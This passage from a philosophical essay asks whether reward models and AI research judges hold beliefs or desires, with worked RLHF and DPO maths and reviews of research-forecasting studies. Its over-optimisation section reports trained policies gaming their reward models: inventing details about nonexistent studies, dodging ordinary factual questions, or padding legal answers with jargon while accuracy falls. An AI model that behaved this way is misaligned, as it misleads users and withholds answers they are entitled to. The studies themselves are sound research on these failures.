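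Kant did not extend this to every favourable judgment. He thought that calling a thing useful, or good for something, applies a concept of what the thing is for, and that our pleasure in what is good does involve an interest in its existence. A malaria test is promising because of what it is good for, so it belongs with the useful things. His account fits a mathematician who admires a proof better than it fits a foundation that wants a test in its clinics.

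He also held that a person cannot base a judgment of taste on other people's opinions. If a hundred people praise a poem that a reader does not enjoy, she may begin to doubt her taste, but their praise cannot make her find the poem beautiful. On this view, a judge that accurately predicts which proofs mathematicians will admire has a lot of information about taste but no taste of its own. Hume's standard, the joint verdict of qualified judges, is more favorable to such a predictor because its rate of agreement with those judges is a meaningful measure. A journal that wants to know which proof its readers will admire can use the prediction whichever philosopher is right about what "taste" means.

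### From human judges to any judge

Poincaré's sieve and Damasio's bodily alarms are accounts of how people cope with too many options and too little time, but they do not establish that every judge must cope the same way. People detect sour milk through disgust at its smell, a response that evolution gave them, but a strip of paper that changes colour in acid can also tell sour milk from fresh without feeling disgust.

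Feelings help people ignore most of their options, weigh unlike things against each other, and stop deliberating at some point. Any judge with many options must do these things somehow, and Elliot's afternoon with the documents shows what can happen when an intelligent person can't. Messimeris and colleagues describe a theory that the ventromedial cortex helps by putting the values of very different things on a common scale, so that the brain can compare a meal with a sum of money. Such a scale is something like a utility function. An AI could have one that represents the foundation's values, and it could follow a simple rule to stop deliberating when further thought is unlikely to change the ranking.

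Such a scale would be belief-like if it only ordered the proposals and changed when the foundation corrected it, and desire-like if it also drove the system to bring about whatever scored highly. Human brains may not divide the two roles cleanly, because the same circuits that compare options also help move us towards them. That would explain why wanting and judging are so hard to separate in people, even in Elliot. An engineer might still be able to build them separately.

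## A reward model trained on human comparisons

Engineers often build judging and acting as separate parts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. People can recognise a good backflip but cannot easily write a formula for one, so the training used two neural networks. The reward model learned to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer. The policy controlled the robot and learned to move in ways that the reward model scored highly. The person spent only about an hour comparing clips.

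Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same method to make OpenAI's GPT-3 more helpful. Their reward model only evaluates answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that scores the answer.

### Fitting scores to people's choices

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. To make the reward model, the researchers took a language model already trained to follow instructions and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score.

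If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the model predicts the raters' choice by the formula

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a larger gap moves the probability closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

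Suppose the answers are two critiques of proposal C, the malaria test. The model gives a score of 1.2 to critique a, which is that the trial is too small, and 0.4 to critique b, which is a question about the budget. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69 per cent chance that a rater will prefer a. The rater chooses b. The training algorithm measures the error by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. That probability was 31 per cent, so the loss is 1.17. If the rater had chosen a, the loss would have been 0.37.

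The algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, which lowers a's score and raises b's. If it could move the two scores directly, a step of size 0.1 would bring them to 1.13 and 0.47, and the prediction would fall from 69 to 66 per cent. But it changes weights that every score depends on, so the scores of other critiques move too, which is how the model comes to judge texts that no rater has seen.

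With enough comparisons, training adjusts the gap between two scores until the predicted split matches the raters' actual split. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a, the best-fitting gap is 0.41. The scores are a good example of a belief-like state because they change when they fail to match the facts. But those facts are people's choices, which may differ from the quality of the critiques. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, two contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well. The models were right 72 per cent of the time for contractors whose rankings they had trained on and 70 per cent of the time for other contractors.

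The network did not have to want anything to learn this, but other people had to provide thousands of verdicts.

### What a score does not measure

It is tempting to read a high score as a sign that the model likes an answer very much. But if we add 100 to both scores in the example, they become 101.2 and 100.4, the difference is still 0.8, and the prediction and the loss are exactly as before. The same holds for any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x:

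[r(x, a) + f(x)] − [r(x, b) + f(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

Training therefore doesn't determine how high the scores for a prompt should be. Ouyang and colleagues set the level themselves by making the average score for answers written by their contractors zero.

This alone doesn't show that scores are unlike desires, because an economist can also add 100 to the utility of every outcome without changing what a person would choose. But she has to add the same amount to every outcome, or she may change which ones the person prefers. With a reward model trained this way, the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. So if a critique of proposal C scores 3 and a poem about the sea scores 1, it doesn't follow that the model ranks the critique above the poem.

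Differences between scores mean more than single scores, but they do not measure strength of desire either. They reflect how predictable the raters' choices are, which is little evidence of how much anyone, including the model, cares about those choices. Suppose 99 per cent of raters slightly prefer a critique without a spelling mistake to the same critique with one. The difference in scores that fits their choices is 4.6. If raters are evenly divided over two critiques that recommend opposite decisions about a risky vaccine, the difference is zero, even if they feel strongly about it.

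### Training a policy on the scores

In the next stage, the reward model scores answers written by a policy, which is another language model. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. If nothing held the policy back, it could drift towards strange texts unlike any that the raters had compared, where the scores mean little. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting, and the algorithm tries to maximise

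E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the best possible policy under this objective. If π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y to prompt x, then the best policy's probability is

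π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes Z(x) by the same factor as the numerator, so it makes no difference here either.

Suppose the starting model could write only critiques a and b, and wrote each half the time. With β = 1, the best policy writes a 69 per cent of the time, which is how often the reward model predicts that raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, it writes a 99.97 per cent of the time. The reward model's prediction is the same in both cases, and the policy changes only because the penalty for drifting from the starting model is ten times smaller.

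### Which way the scores fit

The first stage of training adjusts the scores to match the raters' judgments, and the second adjusts the answers to earn higher scores. The scoring therefore seems to change from a belief into a desire.

Suppose the detective in Anscombe's example gives his record of the man's shopping to a second shopper, who uses it as a shopping list. If the record lists butter and the second shopper buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. The writing is the same, but he is using it differently from the detective. It can still be wrong as a record if the first man actually bought margarine, and then the writing needs correcting.

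The reward model's direction of fit therefore does not reverse in the second stage. Its weights usually stay fixed, and it does nothing to bring about high-scoring answers. If researchers find that it scores critiques differently from the raters, they correct the scores. Christiano and colleagues ran the two stages at the same time, so human comparisons continued to correct the reward model while its scores were used to train the policy.

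The reversal is easier to see in the reward model, policy and training algorithm taken together. When the answers don't match the scores, the scores persist, and training uses them to change the answers until they match. The scores therefore act roughly as a desire-like state does. But engineers built this system to pass on what other people want, so the state is borrowed from those people. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas explains that the reward in machine learning is simply the researcher's way of communicating what the machine should achieve.

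The policy is the hardest part to classify. Training on the reward model's scores gives it tendencies, but it doesn't store the scores themselves. Whether a tendency to write critiques that raters like counts as wanting something depends on which theory of desire one accepts.

### One network that scores and writes

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. Instead of calculating a policy from scores, one can calculate the scores for which a given policy would be best:

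r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. The rest of the score depends on how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to write the answer. Suppose β = 1, and training has doubled the probability of critique a and halved that of b. Their scores then differ by ln 4, or 1.39, which predicts that 80 per cent of raters prefer a.

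This makes a reward model unnecessary. Engineers can adjust the policy itself until its implied scores predict the raters' comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked at least as well as existing methods and was much simpler to run.

A DPO network uses the same weights to predict raters' choices and to write text. If a rater chooses b when the network predicted a, training can correct the prediction only by making the network more likely to write b relative to a. Changing what the network "believes" about raters therefore also changes what it tends to do. This is close to the view Lewis attacked, that wanting something is the same as believing it is good, except that "good" here means that raters would choose it.

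Even so, judging and acting remain separate uses of the network. A foundation could give it two critiques written by other people and calculate the implied scores to see which one raters would probably prefer, without having the network write anything. The foundation would also need a copy of the starting model, because the scores come from comparing the trained network with that model. When the network does write, it does so without calculating the score. DPO therefore shows that a single set of weights can encode both an evaluation and a tendency to act on it, but it gives no reason to think the evaluation would be less accurate if the foundation never let the network write.

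### Reward, agency and desire

According to the dispositional theory of desire, a man who turns on every radio he finds wants the radios to be on, even if he gets no pleasure from it and has no reason he can give. The philosopher Warren Quinn invented this man, known as Radioman, because it seems wrong to say he wants the radios on. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder avoid the problem by defining desire through learning. On their reward theory, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning.

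Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer, who steps back as his partner approaches, then sees her smile. If the smile makes his brain release a signal that strengthens what he just did, then he desires the smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval. The signal depends on a comparison between the reward his brain expected and the reward it received.

A high score plays a similar role when a policy learns. So if the theory applies to machines at all, the whole training setup plausibly desires answers with whatever features earn high scores. The reward model alone does not, because it doesn't learn from the scores it gives. It learns in a different way, from labels showing which answer the rater chose.

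Schroeder, however, holds that a lasting desire consists in the reward system being organised so that representing the desired thing helps to produce a reward signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is the part organised this way. It would then give the whole system its desires without having any of its own, much as an eye is part of how a person sees but does not see by itself.

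Pober thinks desires depend on the reward a system expects rather than the reward it receives. His character Marge is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have wanted frog legs before she tasted them, because her reward system was already set to respond well to them. On Pober's version, she comes to want them once she expects to enjoy them. This matters for language models because many reinforcement learning algorithms use an extra network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model. On Pober's theory, then, weights that only judged answers in the reward model could be part of a desire in the value function, where training uses their output as an expectation of reward.

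Both versions of the theory seem to have the odd implication that a chatbot loses its desires when its training ends, even though it answers exactly as it did the day before. A company needs only the policy to answer customers' questions. Once it stops the training and removes the reward model and the value function, no answer triggers learning. Someone who accepts the theory could reply that the chatbot now acts from habit, as people sometimes do.

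In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on agency in machines, asks what a system must have learned before we can say that it has goals. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which a bird acts when it has learned to peck at red pellets because an internal state indicates that they are there. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, passes the same test, though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has learned to answer "panda" because some internal pattern indicates pandas.

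Butlin's solution is to require instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later. He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Suppose one move earns no points but leads to a position where a second move earns many. DQN first learns to value the second move. The next time it reaches that position, it assigns some of that value to the first move. It can therefore learn to choose the first move over one that scores more immediately. AlexNet cannot learn anything like this, because its answer about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

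A reward model resembles AlexNet in every respect that matters to Butlin. It learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and its score for one critique does not affect which critique it reads next. So it judges without having goals, and on his account it is not even a minimal agent. The same conclusion follows from the dispositional theory if the reward model's weights are fixed, because it does not try another method when its scores are wrong.

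The policy is a borderline case under Butlin's criterion, because whether it qualifies depends on whether we count the whole answer or each token as the output. Ouyang and colleagues gave the policy a random prompt, scored its answer and ended the episode, so no answer could affect a later prompt. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the policy opens with a short plan because plans lead to better endings, it behaves instrumentally within a single answer.

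In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. His chapter "Desire in AI", which PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists as forthcoming, considers arguments for and against the further claim that AI systems have desires. Chatbots seem to express desires, and many AI systems learn in ways that resemble the learning behind human and animal desires. But Butlin has also argued, against Schroeder, that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire. If that is right, learning from reward could give a system something like a drive without giving it desires.

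DPO is an awkward case for theories based on learning. It uses fixed pairs of answers labelled with the rater's choice, so there is no reward signal or instrumental learning. By Butlin's criterion, a network trained this way is no more an agent than AlexNet, and on the reward theory its training gives it no desires. Yet Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning on the same scores have the same ideal result. These theories therefore imply that two chatbots could answer every prompt alike even though only one of them had goals. Butlin can accept this, since he builds on the idea that a thing's history sets the standards for what it does, as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. A philosopher who defines desires by dispositions would have to treat both chatbots the same way. None of these theories implies that the reward model desires good critiques,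 although they differ about the policy.

### Reward as evidence

The scores look less like wants if reward signals are evidence about something else, as de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes in *Evidentialism about Reward*. He calls this basic value, a quantity that the mind estimates and tries to increase. His proposal addresses a puzzle about people and animals. Reward has to be both a simple signal that an inborn mechanism can send and what the creature is ultimately trying to get. The taste of sugar is simple enough to be such a signal, but people pursue science and love for more than pleasant signals.

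He compares this with sight. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the light. In the same way, a person can want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before tasting it. And a person who learns that a pleasant signal came from pressing a button can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion once we know how it works.

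Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case of de Font-Reaulx's model in which one number is both the evidence and the target. RLHF usually works like this. Engineers know that a score is a fallible guide to what raters value, but the algorithm raises the score regardless. A learner built on his plan would keep a separate estimate of what the raters value and treat each score as one more observation. If it learned that bullet points had inflated a critique's score, it could ignore that part of the score. It would have more accurate beliefs about value, but it would still need something to turn them into action.

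De Font-Reaulx also describes how such learning can fail. If healthy eating matters but the learning signal is sweetness, the learner's estimates go wrong however long it practises. Reward models often mislead the policies trained on them in a similar way.

### Answers that score well and are bad

When training pushes the score up after the quality of the answers has stopped rising, researchers call it over-optimisation. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured it with small models from several families. They needed a standard of quality to compare the scores with, so they averaged two larger reward models and checked the results with other AI judges. Then they calculated how much of the gain in score came without a matching gain in quality:

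unbacked share = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in score)

If the score rises by 2 units and quality by 1, the unbacked share is half. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41 and 66 per cent, depending on the combination of policy and reward model. In one run, it rose from 7 per cent after 50 steps to 39 per cent at the end, and quality levelled off after about 370 steps. Quality did not collapse, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting.

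They also asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist. An honest model would say it cannot verify them. Neither kind of reward model checked facts, but they favoured different styles. Those built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on them invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. Those built on Llama favoured answers that seemed diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. Policies trained on them invented details in only 17 and 30 per cent of cases, but they also left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered. A grant reviewer trained in this way might cite made-up studies or merely advise consulting the literature, depending on which reward model was used.

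The damage was much worse in *Better Call Reward* (2026), where a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a 320-question test. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. An index of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

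Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found a regular pattern behind such failures. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a small one, quality by the large model's standard first rose and then fell. They also tried a method called best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, quality followed the formula

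R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty for drifting. Quality is highest when d = α/(2β), and beyond that point more optimisation makes the answers worse.

Part of the explanation is that picking the highest score also favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose a score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, and both vary by the same amount. Then an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. A foundation that picks the best-scoring of 5,000 critiques will find a better one than if it picks from five, but error will also inflate the winning score more. Simple random errors like these would slow the improvement but not reverse it. Since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, something else must also have gone wrong, such as larger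 errors on answers unlike those in the training data.

Over-optimisation can happen whenever something selects hard for an imperfect measure, even if the policy doesn't want a high score. It happens with best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps only its top-scoring answer. It also happens with DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and two related methods, at three model sizes.

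### Whether a judge that cared would be safer

A human reviewer who cared about malaria would presumably be upset to learn that she had recommended a critique full of invented studies. But she would have had to look up the studies to find out that they were invented, no matter how much she cared. For the same reason, a reward model with her concern would not necessarily be harder to fool.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit that makes the point precise. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true quality varies with standard deviation s. M is the number of comparisons that raters have made, p is the fraction of answers in the pool that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is how far the policy may drift in KL divergence. Then the average improvement in quality over the starting model is at most

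s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

If drift carries little penalty, the comparisons set the limit, which rises very slowly. Doubling it might require increasing 1 + 2pM from 10 to 10,000. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality, a law of this form fitted the results closely.

The proof covers every way of choosing an answer from the comparisons, whatever scores one fits to them. A judge that badly wanted good answers but had only the same comparisons would therefore face the same limit as one that wanted nothing. The theorem does not cover a judge with other sources of knowledge. A malaria researcher, for example, knows far more about trials than a few thousand rankings could teach her, and that knowledge, rather than a desire for good answers, protects her from error.

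According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason in words before giving a verdict beat models that answer at once on ordinary tests, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them. Richer feedback seems more useful. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only an expert model's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps of each update. One that also learned the expert's written comments held up significantly better.

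Caring could still matter by changing what the judge does. A reviewer who wants the malaria test to work may ask for the raw data, telephone a clinic, or grow suspicious of a critique that seems too good. Engineers can build in some of these ways of getting new evidence without giving the judge any desires. Christiano and colleagues kept asking people for comparisons while the policy was learning, which stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Wang and colleagues tried random audits, which replaced the usual score with the better measure of quality and subtracted a penalty if the two were too far apart. They made the penalty smaller as audits became more frequent, keeping the product of audit probability and penalty size constant. Under this rule, auditing 20 per cent of answers instead of 2 per cent raised the policy's win rate in comparisons by about 4 percentage points,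 while rare audits with heavy penalties did little better than no audits.

What the judge cares about also matters. A judge that cares about giving an accurate verdict has a reason to check whether proposal C's pilot study exists, and no reason to hope for a particular result. A judge that cares about getting a malaria test into clinics also has a reason to check, but it has a motive to believe that the study exists.

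## Judges that predict what scientists will value

Engineers have to pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, but scientists judge one another's work every time they decide what to cite. Tong and colleagues used those decisions to train a model called Scientific Judge. They started with 2.1 million papers posted online up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. Without this matching, the model might have learned mainly that old papers and papers in crowded fields collect more citations. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30 per cent of the larger count, which left 696,758 pairs.

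The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and has to say which one "has a higher citation count". It writes out some reasoning and then answers A or B. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. During training the model makes eight attempts at each pair, and the algorithm compares the reward r of each attempt with the rewards of all eight:

advantage = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

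Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If six of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A mistake on a pair the model usually gets right therefore gets a large penalty.

This procedure never rewards the model for the success of an idea. Suppose one paper describes a better malaria test that few people will cite, and the other describes a fashionable technique that will soon be forgotten but will have more citations when they are counted. The model earns its reward by picking the fashionable technique. If a desire-like state directed at better malaria tests swayed its answer, it would lose the reward. So if training gives Scientific Judge anything like a desire, it is most likely directed at answering correctly about citations.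 By Butlin's criterion, the model is a borderline case, as a policy is, because it writes out reasoning before it answers.

Tong and colleagues showed the model every test pair twice, with the order of the papers swapped, and counted it as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and a model that always picked the first paper would score zero. Training raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter version from 66.3 to 80.6 per cent. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.7 per cent. Training also raised the 30-billion-parameter version's score on papers unlike those it had trained on.

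| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same fields and period | 66.3 | 80.6 |
| Papers published in 2025 | 71.6 | 78.2 |
| All fields, after training on computer science alone | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Biology papers from a different archive | 45.0 | 71.2 |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 87.7 |

Some of these tests are easier or narrower than they look. For the peer-review test, Tong and colleagues used only submissions in the top and bottom tenth by score, and the typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. They collected the citation counts in December 2025, so "impact" for papers published that year reflects at most a year of citations. The model trained only on computer science got worse at mathematics, falling from 70.5 to 63.9 per cent. Still, a model that had learned only citation habits should not have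 improved so much at predicting what reviewers think.

### A model that proposes ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the Judge, with 4 billion parameters and 75.3 per cent accuracy, to train a second model called Scientific Thinker. The Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several follow-up ideas. The Judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. An idea that beats two of three others gets a reward of 0.67.

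The Thinker is a policy in the sense of the last section, and its reward is only indirectly tied to whether an idea succeeds. The reward depends on what the Judge picks, the Judge learned from citations, and citations depend on scientists who may be wrong about what will work. Nobody carried out any of the Thinker's proposals.

Instead, three other language models voted on which ideas had more potential impact. They chose the trained 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas over its untrained version's 81.5 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent when the starting papers came from later in the year. But Tong and colleagues also trained a Thinker with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had never learned from citations, and its ideas won 73 and 70.5 per cent of the time in the same two tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the Thinker to write ideas that an ordinary language model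 already rated highly. Learning from citations added roughly 10 percentage points, but the language models that voted may favour the same kinds of ideas as the judge.

### Judges that learn from experiments

Other groups have trained judges on how ideas performed when someone tried them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on several benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). The right answer is the method that won on more benchmarks, even if every expert in the field admired the other.

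Before training on this task, GPT-4.1 was correct about 52 per cent of the time. After training on 6,000 past pairs of ideas, and with a program that searched for related papers, it was correct on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had five of them vote on each of 45 pairs from their own specialities. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29. The test was small, and the human score rises to 27 if only the best researcher on each topic is counted, but it shows how far opinion and outcome can diverge. The researchers agreed with their group's majority 75 per cent of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so 69 per cent of the time, so a judge of approval would have had little shared opinion to learn.

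Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public tables of benchmark results. Their trained model, with only 8 billion parameters, judged 77.1 per cent of pairs correctly, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5, under the same strict rule of showing each pair in both orders. The skill was partly specific to language processing. On pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, their best model scored 49.1 per cent and GPT-5 about 46.

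Training a judge to explain its answers was harder than training it only to answer. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to right answers, its accuracy stayed near chance. Training it on the answers alone worked far better. Mule and colleagues had more success with a model that wrote coherent reasoning before each answer. It was right on 71 per cent of pairs, 6 percentage points below the version that only answered. Another of their models was just as accurate but came to justify answers by saying, for example, that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. On each group's main test, the most accurate judge gave no reasons and had been trained only on a list of winners, so nobody had to state the delicate rules that Poincaré doubted a machine could follow.

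Even when a result is the standard, somebody has to decide which results are good. One of Wen and colleagues' examples compares two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. A high success rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences, and people checking the data had to correct cases where software had confused the two. An attacker and a defender could use the same forecast, and the forecaster would not need to favour either.

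### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

Much of AI safety research has no benchmark for deciding which proposal is better, because the harm the research is meant to prevent lies in the future. Baig and colleagues therefore had ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the 92 clear-cut pairs in the finished test, Baig and colleagues estimate agreement among researchers at 77 per cent, up from 53 per cent before any discussion or filtering.

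The last figure is rough. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. When they used only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, the figure was 83 per cent, but this covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts, so a model could do well partly by matching that person's taste.

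Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. The others did no better than chance, within a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Unlike the models, the researchers had the advantage of a discussion. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting.

Baig and colleagues also compared asking models to predict the score that a particular researcher gave after discussion with asking them to use their own research taste. Fable 5 scored 60 per cent both ways. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 per cent when predicting and 62 per cent when using its own taste, while Sonnet 5 scored 52 and 46 per cent respectively. If judging for oneself drew on something that predicting others leaves out, we might expect one approach to score consistently higher. Neither did, though a test of this size could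 easily miss such a difference.

### Ninety thousand proposals and a year of papers

Choosing between two proposals is easier than writing a good one, which is what Zhong and colleagues asked of six language models. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, and another model checked whether each 2026 paper shared its problem, motivation, approach or research plan with any of the proposals. Rare matches count for more. If p is the share of 2026 papers that match some other 2026 paper on a feature, that feature gets the weight

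w = −log₂ p

In machine-learning systems, 43 per cent of papers share a motivation with another paper but only 4 per cent share an approach, so a shared motivation has a weight of about 1.2 and a shared approach about 4.6. Zhong and colleagues then compared the models' score with the score the 2026 papers get when matched against one another. The models reached 18 per cent of that level for ideas and 26 per cent for the literature they cited. The models found the community's problems much more often than its solutions. In one case, the human researchers retrained part of a network, while a model addressing the same problem left the network unchanged and proposed adding components around it.

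To find out whether the unmatched proposals were missed opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals with a human counterpart and 26 for those without one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models have poor taste, and that this is more than "a mere difference in preference".

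The reviewers' scores suggest that most of the unmatched proposals were weak. But the reviewers guessed that 86 per cent of the proposals came from an AI, so the review was not very blind, and the published papers may have had an advantage because they described ideas that had already been tried. Matching was also a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5.

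### Missing knowledge or missing preferences

The models may score poorly because they lack information about which techniques work, what others have tried, and what researchers look for. In that case, facts and practice should improve their judgment. Another possible explanation is that they have no stake in the research and so miss what a committed scientist would notice. Even a well-informed model should then fall short until it cares how the project turns out.

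Wen and colleagues' results favour the first explanation for their kind of task. When they trained GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs, its accuracy rose only from 45 to 53.7 per cent. GPT-3.5 is an older model whose knowledge ended almost three years earlier, and they suspect that it lacked both reasoning ability and recent knowledge. Before any training, GPT-4.1 was right 53 per cent of the time with summaries of whole related papers and 39 per cent with abstracts. The experts, who had spent years in their fields, were right less than half the time. They each received $50 and had no stake in either idea, so this was not a test of scientists judging projects they cared about. Their result does suggest that caring about a field is not enough to tell which of its ideas will work.

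Much of the disagreement between the safety researchers also came from differences in belief. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know of earlier work. Only 21 per cent came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

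Zhong and colleagues' results are harder to explain by a shortage of facts. Telling the models more about their field barely improved the match, and having them write up to 17 times as many proposals didn't help much either. Models that may have seen the 2026 papers in training matched fewer of them than models that could not have. But the models may have lacked knowledge of how to turn a problem into a workable method. Scientists learn this partly by trying things, and a list of a field's popular topics doesn't teach it.

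A further experiment by Baig and colleagues shows why the two explanations are difficult to separate. They asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own predictions of what the researchers would choose (0.56 to 0.83), but only weakly with the researchers' actual choices (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to choose the proposals that the models rated as more novel (0.36 to 0.51), yet the models gave novelty almost no weight in their predictions. These results could have come from either a false belief about what the researchers valued or a leaning towards important-sounding projects that interfered with a correct belief.

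The models had another habit that is hard to explain as ignorance. They were told to judge each proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered the research question it responded to. When two proposals answered the same question, the models still based 42 per cent of their verdicts mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points, though this test covered only 18 pairs. If this habit counts as a preference, the models would have judged better without it.

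None of these studies changed a judge's stake while holding its knowledge fixed, so they cannot rule out that a stake would help. An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same evidence, rewarding one only for accurate predictions and the other also when the projects it chose succeeded. The second copy would have to be kept from learning extra facts from those projects, so that the copies differed only in their stake. The existing studies do show that a judge can improve a great deal without any reward for the success of the ideas, since Scientific Judge and both outcome forecasters learned only from whether they picked the right answer.

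### Approval in inverted commas

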